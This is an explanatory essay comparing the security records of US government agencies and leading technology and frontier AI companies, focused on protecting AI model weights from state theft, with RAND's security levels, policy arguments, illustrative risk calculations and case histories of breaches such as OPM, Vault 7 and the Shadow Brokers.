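# Do government agencies secure valuable assets better than leading technology companies?

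## What is being compared, and how security is graded

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are stored as model weights, files of learned numbers that anyone with enough computing power can copy and run. Some people argue that companies can keep these files from foreign intelligence services only in partnership with the state. Others answer that firms such as Google already defend their systems better than many government agencies defend theirs. Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it concerns other assets, such as personnel files, email and source code.

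### Model weights, and why a copy is enough

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until its output is useful. The final numbers, called weights, are the product of the developer's spending on computers, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND is an American policy research organisation, and much of the vocabulary people now use to discuss the security of weights comes from its study.

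A thief avoids nearly all of that cost. Besides the weights, RAND wrote, the thief needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture, the arrangement of the model's parts, from the weights. RAND put the computing power at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or enforce its usage rules on it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research needed. The developer still has the original, but nobody can recall the copy. By early 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time.

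Model weights are easier to protect than most government secrets in some ways and harder in others. The file runs to terabytes, so a transfer is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password or a short memo, and most staff can use the model through software that never gives them the file. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer has to run it on machines that answer requests from outside. An intelligence agency can leave its archive disconnected, so in this one respect its record of keeping the archive safe reflects an easier problem.

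### The parts of each side

"The government" covers organisations with very little in common. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the network security of about a hundred civilian bodies outside defence and intelligence. Its *Federal Civilian Executive Branch Agencies List* includes the Treasury and the State Department as well as the Marine Mammal Commission and the Commission of Fine Arts. *Federal Cybersecurity* (Jaikaran, 2021), a background paper for Congress, explains that, by law, the White House budget office gives these agencies strategic support, the Department of Homeland Security gives operational support, and each agency carries out its own security measures. An agency's defences therefore depend heavily on its own staff and money, and an average across the list would describe hardly any of its members.

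The military and the intelligence agencies work under separate arrangements. They keep their most sensitive material on classified networks, which are separated from the internet and open only to people with a security clearance (government permission to see secrets, granted after a background investigation). They also run ordinary email, websites and payroll systems. A break-in at the Pentagon may therefore not reach a classified network, and reports of breaches do not always make clear whether one was involved. The line between civilian and military is also blurred, since the Department of Energy is on CISA's civilian list but looks after the country's nuclear warheads.

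The companies also fall into two groups. Leading technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are very large firms that do their own security engineering and build their own data centres. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Google DeepMind belongs to both groups because it is part of Google. OpenAI and Anthropic are much younger firms that rent a large share of their computing from others. RAND noted that an organisation gains a variety of protections by using a modern cloud provider, but the provider does not vet its customer's researchers or decide which of them may access the model weights. Google's security record is therefore good evidence about Google DeepMind but weaker evidence about a developer that rents Google's machines.

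### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND grouped attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), based on what they can bring to a single operation. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker a system at each level should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Example of the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
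| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | A famous criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee |
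| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on routine business |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | One of the few operations that a leading state ranks highest |

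RAND puts insiders, people with authorised access who steal, leak or sabotage, in the same class as criminal gangs because it judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment. An insider has far less money and skill than a gang but doesn't have to break in.

State attackers, meaning hacking or spying operations that a government runs or directs, occupy the top two classes, OC4 and OC5, and the dispute over weights is about SL4 and SL5. Those two levels are far apart. RAND estimated that the most capable states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful. The assurance is also weaker at SL5. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most OC5 operations.

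The measures get steadily more intrusive:

- SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login and software updates.
- SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, in guarded data centres, and brings in outside reviewers.
- SL3 cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that hinders copying, and adds a programme against insiders.
- SL4 isolates the storage, caps in hardware how fast data can leave, and uses confidential computing, a technique that shields data from the rest of the machine even while a chip is working on it.
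- SL5 puts the stored weights on a completely isolated network, supervises everyone who enters, and requires protection equivalent to what the government demands for its own top secret compartments.

RAND also asked for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may hold many zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about) and may already be able to get through any one layer.

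These levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods of attack, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. The specialists helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against, and adjusted the results after further rounds of consultation. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, so the upper levels are less certain. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

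RAND also stressed that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company with superb software security is still vulnerable if it hires carelessly. A single grade can therefore hide important differences between governments and companies.

### Whether level 5 is within reach

On Security Level 5 (SL5), RAND wrote in 2024, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," and added that meeting all the requirements would likely take help from the national security community. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the RAND study's lead author, Nevo, argued that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states. Nevo thought a data centre that could do both was unlikely to be built without US government support, and that full-scale facilities would cost tens of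 billions of dollars.

That verdict has since softened. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities that engineers could build now with proven technologies. The main components include data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. The design depends on little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and it covers inference (running a finished model) but not training. It is still a design, and RAND recommended that interested parties begin detailed engineering and prototypes. It therefore answers the 2024 statement for a government office that wants to consult a finished model in a sealed building, but does much less for a company that constantly retrains its models and sells access to millions of people.

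*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of requirements from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. It is meant to give AI companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledged contributors include security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The draft borrows its building requirements from the government's construction rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Government personnel vetting is harder for a company to copy. The draft sets out five tiers of vetting and monitoring, which Thiergart and colleagues called the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but it leaves open whether a company can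 vet its staff well enough without the state.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, are worth stealing as well as the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to cover them and kept the same five classes of attacker. An insight may fit into a few sentences, so it can leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, which a cap on outgoing data does nothing to stop. The upper levels call for measures that greatly affect employees' lives, including strict travel rules at level 4, and security-cleared staff and on-site living quarters at level 5. The researchers concluded that some of these measures may not be feasible without government help.

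### Three questions that people often confuse

Civilian agencies publish a fair amount about their own failings, so audits and breach reports bear directly on whether the average agency protects its systems better than the leading technology companies do. That comparison settles little about the security of frontier weights, though, because nobody proposes to store them at the average agency.

Comparing the best-protected government systems with the best company systems means comparing a classified network with, for example, the innermost systems at Google. Evidence on which is more secure is scarce because both owners keep the details secret. RAND uses the government's rules as its standard for SL5, which shows that it respects those rules but does not show that the networks following them stay secure. RAND's examples of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security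 include American intelligence agencies as well as Google and Microsoft.

The comparison most relevant to policy is between a company with government help and the same company alone. Government help could make the company safer even if the government protects its own computers poorly, because the government may have something the company lacks, such as secret intelligence about attackers or the legal power to investigate job applicants. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) took this view, writing that AI labs face state threats beyond what any single company can handle. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI labs and governments. They disclosed that the paper's recommendations could enlarge the firm's market, and RAND had the paper independently reviewed for that reason.

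*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares forms of government help that range from compulsory standards with government inspectors to voluntary access to the state's vetting and penetration testing, in which hired or official hackers try to break in. *After Mythos*, an IAPS policy paper, proposes an option near the voluntary end, in which the NSA would extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights.

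The two camps contradict each other less than they seem to once these questions are separated. Google may well run tighter systems than most of the agencies on CISA's list and still be unable to stop an OC5 operation on its own. The claim that *only* a partnership can protect weights is harder to establish, because it requires both that the company would fail alone and that it would succeed with help. Some of the experts RAND consulted doubted that anyone could succeed.

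### What "better" could mean

The simplest measure of security is the number of thefts, but that number depends partly on how often attackers try. Jaikaran split an agency's risk into the threats it faces, its own vulnerabilities and the consequences of a successful attack, and a count of thefts mixes the first two. If an agency faces 100 serious attempts and five succeed, while a company faces ten and one succeeds, the company has suffered fewer thefts but the agency has stopped a larger share of attempts (95 per cent against 90). The kind of incident also matters, because an organisation can be good at preventing one kind and poor at preventing another. Ransomware that shuts an office down for a week harms the availability of its data, whereas the theft of model weights is a loss of confidentiality.

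Another measure is speed of detection, which security teams track as dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and discovery. Discovery can help a great deal before a full copy of the weights has left the building, but not much afterward. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to get out, so a defender who notices within a week can stop most of it from leaving. The specialists RAND consulted argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

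"Better" might also mean smaller losses from a breach. An agency that divides its records well can have one office's correspondence stolen without exposing the rest. Losses are harder to limit this way with model weights, because anyone who obtains the complete file has the complete model.

RAND's levels describe resistance to stronger attackers, which is the measure that best fits the dispute over weights but also the hardest to observe. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A clean record may therefore mean that defences are strong, that the best attackers were not interested, or that nobody has discovered a theft yet.

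## Arguments from incentives, powers and skills

A state can steal a secret without anyone finding out, so much of the dispute relies on reasoning about what governments and companies can do and what they stand to lose.

### The case for the state

The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner argued that the leading AI companies guarded their secrets about as well as a random start-up. He thought they could improve a great deal by themselves, but that no company could hold out once China's intelligence services made AI their first priority. He argued that private companies lack expertise in attacks by states, and that only the government has the infrastructure and know-how to protect secrets that matter to national defence. The chapter cites an unnamed security expert's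 estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that getting the probability into single digits would require more or less a government project. This estimate is one person's guess, and readers cannot check it.

Two articles from 2025 argue that AI companies cannot secure their models alone, but they propose different levels of government involvement. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would leave low-risk models unregulated and treat high-risk ones, along with the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff would need clearances, and the government would audit the data centres. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that companies lack the government's "unique tools, authorities,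 and resources". It proposes much lighter measures, none of which requires the government to hold the model weights: intelligence briefings about who is targeting AI developers, voluntary security guidance, and a lead agency to coordinate the help.

The government can imprison people for leaking secrets, whereas a company acting alone can only dismiss them and sue. Aschenbrenner wanted employees to face prison for leaking. American law already makes the theft of trade secrets a crime, even when the secrets belong to a company, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI secrets. But prosecutors in such cases must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner, so careless talk at a party is unlikely to qualify. Classification would discourage careless talk, because people who discuss classified work carelessly can lose their clearance and therefore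 their job. Neither trade-secret law nor classification does much to deter a hacker working for a foreign government from inside that country.

Clearances are also meant to reduce the threat from insiders. A company can check references and criminal records, but it can't search intelligence files or send federal investigators to question an applicant's acquaintances. Beyond an initial check, Aschenbrenner had in mind regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave. Arnold would add continuous security training. Vetting on this scale also produces files worth stealing, a risk its supporters rarely dwell on. Aschenbrenner's list of successful state attacks includes the theft of 22 million clearance files from the American government.

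Governments are also practised at deception. During the Second World War the British government attributed its pilots' success at night to carrots, to hide that their aircraft carried radar. False reports work well when an enemy can't easily test them. A spy who hears four different figures for a secret aircraft's top altitude learns little until they can tell which is true. Deception works less well for model weights, because a thief who steals five files, four of them decoys, can load each one and ask it some hard questions. Decoys might still waste an intruder's time or set off an alarm, but companies can plant those too. Deception works better for algorithmic insights, because a rival may need an expensive training run to find out that a stolen idea doesn't work.

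Another supposed advantage of government agencies is patience. Classification rules commonly protect a document for 25 years or more, longer than many companies last, and officials apply them without estimating each secret's value. A company is more likely to spend on a secret in proportion to the profit it expects. Newer models soon overtake old ones, so planning decades ahead matters little for protecting weights, but it matters more for construction. Both Aschenbrenner and Arnold stressed that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months, and a government can pay for a building long before it needs the space.

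The argument about profit is probably the strongest of these. Aschenbrenner called security a tragedy of the commons because a company whose research is slowed by 10 per cent by strict measures falls behind its rivals, though the country would be better off if all of them accepted the delay. People in the industry recognise the problem. In his newsletter *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, listed a massive increase in security among the steps that companies may regret if very powerful AI takes longer to arrive than some expect.

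Anthropic may have been under the same pressure in May 2025, when it announced that it was applying its "ASL-3" protections, a tier of safeguards in its own safety policy. *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform* pointed out that the company had narrowed the tier's security requirement about a week earlier. The protections no longer had to stop theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt was unsure, since outsiders did not know how many employees had that access. Anthropic may simply have decided that the original wording was unrealistic, but it was still writing the standard, revising it and deciding when it had met it.

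No hard data supports these premises, so even someone who finds them all persuasive has good reason to be no more than about 80 per cent confident that governments keep secrets better.

### The case for the companies

The companies' advantages are mostly in skill and speed. They can pay specialists more than civil service scales allow, and they can hire quickly. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes a time when the team was two people working part time. By early 2024 it had grown to a few dozen, under a leader with long experience at Google. The speaker still thought the industry was behind, but few agencies could expand a specialist team that fast or recruit its leader from Google.

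Leading technology companies also control more of their own hardware and software than civilian agencies do. A company that builds its data centres and writes much of the software that runs in them can redesign its login system and the servers behind it together, then make every team adopt the change. A civilian agency usually buys its systems from contractors under procurement rules meant to prevent waste and favouritism. It may have to wait for next year's budget to replace them, and meanwhile it keeps old software running because tax returns or benefit payments depend on it.

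This is a good reason to expect agencies to fix known weaknesses more slowly. It applies less to a purpose-built government facility for model weights, which would have no old software to maintain. It is also a weaker argument for frontier developers that rent their computing, since they can't redesign their provider's servers.

Competition is also supposed to improve security, because customers can leave a provider that loses their data. Aschenbrenner accepted part of this point and said AI companies should copy the security Google gives customer data. But customers pay to keep their own files safe. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the model they use, their files would be untouched and the model would work as before, so the market rewards companies much less for protecting weights.

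Arnold also reported a broader argument about motive in order to reject it. Supporters of light regulation say that AI companies already have strong reasons to be careful, since they don't want China to dominate or their own systems to cause a catastrophe. The people who run the companies may have these motives, but that doesn't settle how much they should spend on security or what they should do when a competitor spends less.

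Many of the measures that Aschenbrenner listed don't require state power. A company can disconnect a data centre from the internet, make staff work in shielded rooms, and require several people to approve any code before it runs. But it can't grant clearances, prosecute leakers or order the NSA to test its defences. According to The Cipher Brief's article, some experts think it is impossible to defend internet-connected systems against states with today's commercial security products. If they are right, an agency that buys the same products has the same problem.

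### An argument about Google

Commenters argued the two cases against each other under *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Hobbhahn asked how companies should prepare if AI could replace their top researchers by 2027. He assumed that the American government and military would protect the leading project, both physically and against hackers.

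A commenter, JenniferRM, who worked at Google for about four years from 2014, objected that Google was already better at digital security than the American government. JenniferRM cited *The Interview*, a comedy that mocked North Korea's leader. After North Korean hackers broke into Sony, which had made the film, Google released it online despite threats against anyone who did so, and there were no reports of successful retaliation against Google.

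JenniferRM's more interesting claim was that Google had planned for coercion. China's government might place someone inside Google, or find an employee with relatives in China, and threaten the family. According to JenniferRM, Google had divided sensitive powers among several keyholders, so that no single person could do what a blackmailer demanded. A threat would then achieve nothing, and the family would be safer because everyone knew it. Aschenbrenner, who argued for the state, wanted the same kind of control. But it works only if it covers every way of reaching the weights. Dividing powers doesn't help if an intruder finds a software flaw that bypasses the approval step, and a patient intelligence service might recruit more than one keyholder.

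Another commenter in the same thread called it "straightforwardly false" that Google kept its large models very securely. This commenter replied that many parts of the American government can also withstand North Korea, and that surviving one North Korean operation is far easier than surviving every Chinese operation against a wide range of targets. The commenter thought parts of Google were better at security than parts of the government, but doubted that Google was better across the board and thought it hard to grade either as a whole.

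Both also cited Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework described its lowest level of security, the "status quo", as industry-standard controls such as multifactor login and red-team tests, in which authorised attackers probe the defences. It equated the next level up with roughly the third of RAND's five security levels. The critic concluded that Google was below RAND's third level, and so was not secure against ordinary insiders. JenniferRM answered that the "status quo" label hid large differences between companies. Many companies have some of these controls in some departments, while Google, in JenniferRM's account, carried out all of them well and tested the results every year.

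The critic's argument is stronger. A company has good reason to claim a higher level if it can, and Aschenbrenner, who thought Google DeepMind was perhaps the most secure of the AI developers, read the framework the same way. JenniferRM relied on an employee's impression that was by then several years old. The silence after *The Interview* is also weak evidence, because nobody knows how hard North Korea tried. Still, JenniferRM was right that a label is little evidence of how well people carry out the work behind it, and this is as true of agencies as of Google.

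Brass and Hobbhahn were both arguing about a standard well below what is needed to stop the strongest attackers. Brass, commenting on a plan that called for RAND's fourth security level, noted that companies at only that level should expect the theft to succeed if the most capable states made it a top priority. Hobbhahn thought it was probably impossible to put every level-five measure in place within two or three years.

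### Who pays for a theft

A company weighs the price of a security measure against the reduction it expects in its own losses. In a hypothetical case, a measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly risk of theft from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the company $400 million in lost business and the rest of the country $4 billion. On average the measure saves the company 5 per cent of $400 million, or $20 million a year, so a company that considers only its own finances will reject it. The country as a whole, including the company, saves 5 per cent of $4.4 billion, or $220 million a year, which is more than four times the measure's price.

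The gap between the two calculations depends on the thief. The Cipher Brief's article described a commercial danger: a Chinese company could use a stolen model to train smaller and cheaper ones (a technique known as distillation) and then undercut the original. The developer would bear that loss directly. But if an intelligence service used the weights only for its own hacking and analysis, the developer might lose no sales and might never learn of the theft. Companies therefore have the least financial motive to guard against intelligence services, the attackers this dispute is about.

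Aschenbrenner conceded that financial trading firms, by contrast, keep their secrets remarkably well, even though an employee could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to wipe out a firm's advantage. When a trading firm's method leaks, other traders copy it and the profits vanish, so the firm bears nearly the whole loss. Private companies can evidently be very good at secrecy when they bear the losses from their own failures. The trading firms' record is weaker evidence of how they would fare against a foreign government, which usually has easier ways to make money than stealing a trading formula.

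Government agencies may have less reason than companies to prevent breaches, because they have no customers or share value to lose. The head of a breached agency may have to face a hearing or resign, but the agency carries on and may even get a bigger security budget. Most of the harm falls on the people whose records the intruder took. However, agencies also have less reason than companies to cut corners on security for the sake of sales.

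Intelligence agencies are a partial exception. A leak can expose their sources and ruin operations that took years to prepare, so unlike a civilian licensing office, they suffer from their own mistakes. That motive would be weaker if they were guarding a company's model weights, because they would not have paid to train the model and losing it would not cripple their spying.

A government can also change a company's incentives without guarding anything itself. If every American developer has to accept the same delay, none of them falls behind the others, although foreign competitors are not delayed. Arnold preferred to share the cost and described federal spending on security as a "strategic co-investment". In the hypothetical case above, a subsidy of a little over $30 million a year would be enough to make the measure worthwhile for the company. Either approach needs inspectors who can tell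 whether a system is well defended, rather than just well documented.

### Three routes to the same file

Whether a partner reduces the risk depends on what it does as well as how secure it is. A small calculation, again with invented figures, illustrates this.

Suppose a company keeps one copy of its weights, and a state attacker has three independent ways to steal it: hacking the network, recruiting an employee, and tampering with hardware before delivery. Each has a 10 per cent chance of success in a given year. The chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so the yearly risk of theft is 27.1 per cent.

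A government partner now vets the staff and warns the company about hacking campaigns. This halves the risk from staff and from hacking but leaves the hardware risk unchanged. Arnold, drawing on a report by Gladstone AI, warned that Chinese parts could give spies a way in and that buyers had no alternative supplier. The government has the same difficulty. The total risk still falls to 18.8 per cent.

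| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Chance that every attempt fails | Yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Company alone, three routes at 10% each | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 27.1% |
| Partner halves the risk on two routes | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.812 | 18.8% |
| The same partner also keeps a copy, at 10% risk | 0.812 × 0.9 = 0.731 | 26.9% |
| Partner gives no help but keeps a copy, at 5% risk | 0.729 × 0.95 = 0.693 | 30.7% |

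The 18.8 per cent doesn't depend on the partner's own security record, provided that the company hasn't also given the partner a detailed plan of its defences. A partner can therefore make the company safer without being better at security than the company overall.

The partner may, however, ask for a copy of the weights, perhaps to test the model or use it for its own work. If that copy carries a 10 per cent risk, the total risk rises back to 26.9 per cent, which removes nearly all the benefit of the partnership. If the copy's risk were higher than about 10.2 per cent, the company would have been safer without the partner.

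Skill doesn't remove this problem. In the last row the partner's copy is more than five times as secure as the company's, yet the overall risk goes up, because the thief needs only one of them. The risk would fall to 5 per cent if the company deleted its own copy, leaving only the partner's. But the company could then no longer run the model on its own machines to improve it or sell access to it.

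Real attempts are not independent, and this can raise or lower the result. If both copies run on the same flawed software, an attacker who finds the flaw may get into both, so the second copy adds less risk than the table shows. Attackers also respond to defences. If better vetting and warnings led the attacker to put more effort into hardware, and the risk on that route rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the total with the partner's help would be 23.3 per cent instead of 18.8. That would erase more than half of the improvement, even though the partner had reduced the risk on both routes it covered.

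## Breaches of government agencies

Nobody outside government can measure the risk that a government partner would lose its copy of the weights, so the closest substitute is the record of agencies' past losses. In public American cases, outsiders repeatedly broke into unclassified systems, while most known losses from classified networks came from authorized users.

### Personnel files and office computers

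In 2014 and 2015, intruders whom American officials linked to China stole records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civilian workforce. They took background investigation records on 21.5 million people, personnel records on 4.2 million and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Many of the background records included a questionnaire on which applicants for clearances list their debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. A foreign intelligence service can use these answers to identify people to recruit or blackmail.

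In 2014, OPM removed one intruder from its network but missed a second. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned OPM that March that data was leaving its network. OPM watched the intruder for about two months, then cut off access in late May. Earlier that month, a second intruder had logged in with the credentials of a contractor's employee and installed a backdoor. This intruder copied the background files over the summer, the personnel records in December and the fingerprints the following March. OPM found the break-in in April 2015 with the help of new security tools, about eleven months after it began.

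The Republican majority on the House oversight committee investigated and mostly blamed OPM's leaders. The agency's inspector general had warned about weak security since 2005, and OPM had been slow to require users to log in with a smart card as well as a password, a requirement that would have made the contractor's credentials much less useful to an intruder. The committee's senior Democrat objected that the majority said too little about contractors. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in late 2015 that the DHS system for spotting intrusions at civilian agencies such as OPM had only a limited ability to detect malicious traffic.

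In 2024, hackers broke into the Treasury through a supplier, BeyondTrust, whose software lets technical staff control an employee's computer remotely to fix it. According to MeriTalk (2025), a news site on government technology, hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a key to this service and used it to reach Treasury workstations and some unclassified documents. Stronger passwords at the Treasury would not have helped, because the key bypassed them. Prosecutors later placed the intrusion between about September and December. BeyondTrust noticed it and told the Treasury on 8 December. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reported that the hackers had reached computers used by the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, and her deputy, and that prosecutors had charged twelve Chinese nationals over the breach, including two officers of China's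 Ministry of Public Security.

In May 2026, intruders entered a DHS network that federal, state and local officials use to share unclassified information, including security plans for that summer's football World Cup. According to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026), automated systems and analysts flagged the activity twice, the first time around 15 May, and DHS dismissed both alerts. It declared a breach on 4 June, roughly three weeks after the first alert. In that time, the intruders altered files on the servers, stole files of login credentials and deleted the logs that would have recorded their other actions. Investigators have not named a culprit or established whether the intruders copied any of the shared information.

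DHS called the network an old, unclassified system. Sen. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, pointed out that police and security officials had used it to share intelligence for more than two decades (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). TechRadar suggested that recent staff cuts may have weakened the department's defences. That is plausible, since the alarms worked but the people reading them misjudged them. However, nobody has shown that more analysts would have judged them correctly.

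A breach at the Pentagon's Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps personnel records, lasted about nine months. It affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026). *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the breach to a flaw in a file-sharing system, which the centre discovered on 16 July 2026. The server held unencrypted Social Security numbers along with names and military job specialties. The centre saw no signs of misuse, but it has not disclosed who opened the files or whether they kept copies.

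Criminals as well as spies have breached government agencies. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI investigating alleged ShinyHunters breach of its jobs site* that in September 2026 an extortion group called ShinyHunters defaced the FBI's recruitment site and gave journalists a sample of 5,000 agents' records. The FBI decided to act as if the group had every employee's personal details. Two months later, it was investigating another breach, of the national database police use to look up warrants and missing people. Sabin (2026) wrote in *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* that the attacker's identity was unclear and that the breach could affect anyone who had been arrested or reported missing.

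CISA, which oversees the security of civilian networks, made a simpler mistake. In May 2026 researchers found that an administrator had left keys to some of its cloud accounts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the agency that the exposed files also described how it builds, tests and deploys its own software. They suspected a declining security culture or poor control over contractors, and noted that CISA had lost nearly 1,000 staff. They are political opponents of the administration, so their explanations may be biased, but the leak did happen.

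Officials sometimes lose their jobs over such failures. After a hacker stole data on staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the border protection agency in 2025, the homeland security secretary fired about two dozen FEMA employees, including several technology executives, according to Claims Journal's *FEMA, Customs and Border Protection Staff Data Stolen in Breach* (2025). OPM's director had resigned a decade earlier, but neither the resignation nor the firings stopped other agencies from making similar mistakes.

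These cases support the view that a leading technology company could defend its systems better than many agencies defend theirs. The breaches involved old or exposed systems, stolen credentials and alerts that staff ignored. Nothing public suggests that any of them took the billion-dollar effort of RAND's strongest attacker class. A government that inspected AI companies might well keep its reports on such systems, even though nobody proposes to keep model weights there. A report listing a data centre's weaknesses would be valuable to attackers.

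### Hacking tools stolen from the CIA and the NSA

Intelligence agencies' hacking tools resemble model weights much more closely than personnel files do, because a thief can copy the tools and use them immediately. The agencies that guarded them had money, expert staff and strong reasons to be careful.

In the spring of 2016 Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the CIA's hacking division, copied a large part of the division's work from a development network that had no connection to the internet. His managers had taken away some of his administrator privileges after a dispute with colleagues, but he could still get into the backups. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing the material under the name "Vault 7". The CIA had not noticed the theft until then. In 2024 a court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

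The CIA set up a task force to find out what had gone wrong, and Senator Ron Wyden released parts of its 2017 report three years later. The task force found that:

- the division had not divided most of its sensitive hacking tools into compartments, so staff could reach tools they did not need;
- users shared administrator passwords;
- nothing effective stopped people from copying files to removable drives;
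- old data stayed available to users indefinitely;
- the network did not monitor what its users did.

Its explanation was that the division had put building tools ahead of protecting them. Aschenbrenner expected commercial pressure to make AI companies sacrifice security for speed in the same way. The CIA made this sacrifice even though it had no commercial competitors and stood to lose its own operations if the tools leaked. An agency's interest in protecting its secrets evidently doesn't guarantee that its staff will accept the inconvenience of security measures.

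The task force could estimate only that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because network activity was so poorly logged. Thirty-four terabytes would be enough for seventeen copies of a two-terabyte model. The size of a weight file is supposed to make theft easier to notice, but only if someone measures how much data leaves the network. A limit on outgoing internet traffic would not have helped, since Schulte did not take the data out over the internet.

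The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the finished versions of the CIA's tools and their source code, which were in a better protected folder. Stricter controls seem to have worked within the same division, against the same thief. This is some of the best evidence in the state's favour, but it also means that the CIA knew how to protect the other files and had not done so.

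The loss of the NSA's tools is harder to learn from, because the agency has never publicly explained it. In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the group, or whoever supplied it, may have had them for about three years. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. North Korean hackers used it in May in the WannaCry attack, which locked computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. Russian military hackers used it in June in NotPetya, which the White House estimated did $10 billion of damage.

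An NSA operator may have left the tools on a machine outside the agency, or an insider may have taken them. Investigators arrested an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, that August and found that he had taken home some 50 terabytes of material over about twenty years. Prosecutors never charged him with giving any of it to anyone. Even if Martin had nothing to do with the Shadow Brokers, the NSA had failed for two decades to notice that he was removing secrets.

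Hacking tools are in one respect harder to protect than model weights. To use a tool, an agency has to send it to a target's computer, where the target may capture it, while a developer can run a model for years without sending the weights to a customer. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group was using versions of NSA tools months before the Shadow Brokers published anything, and thought the group had probably picked them up during an NSA attack. But a stolen tool loses value once targets fix the flaw it exploits, whereas no update can make a stolen model stop working. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the tool's release, and WannaCry mostly hit machines whose owners had not installed it.

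### Leakers with clearances

Edward Snowden, whose leaks in June 2013 revealed the extent of NSA surveillance, worked for a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii. He had a top secret clearance and administrator access, which let him collect files from across the network without attracting attention. He began copying files in 2012. The House intelligence committee said he took 1.5 million documents, a figure his supporters dispute. The NSA learned what he had taken after he left the country and newspapers began publishing.

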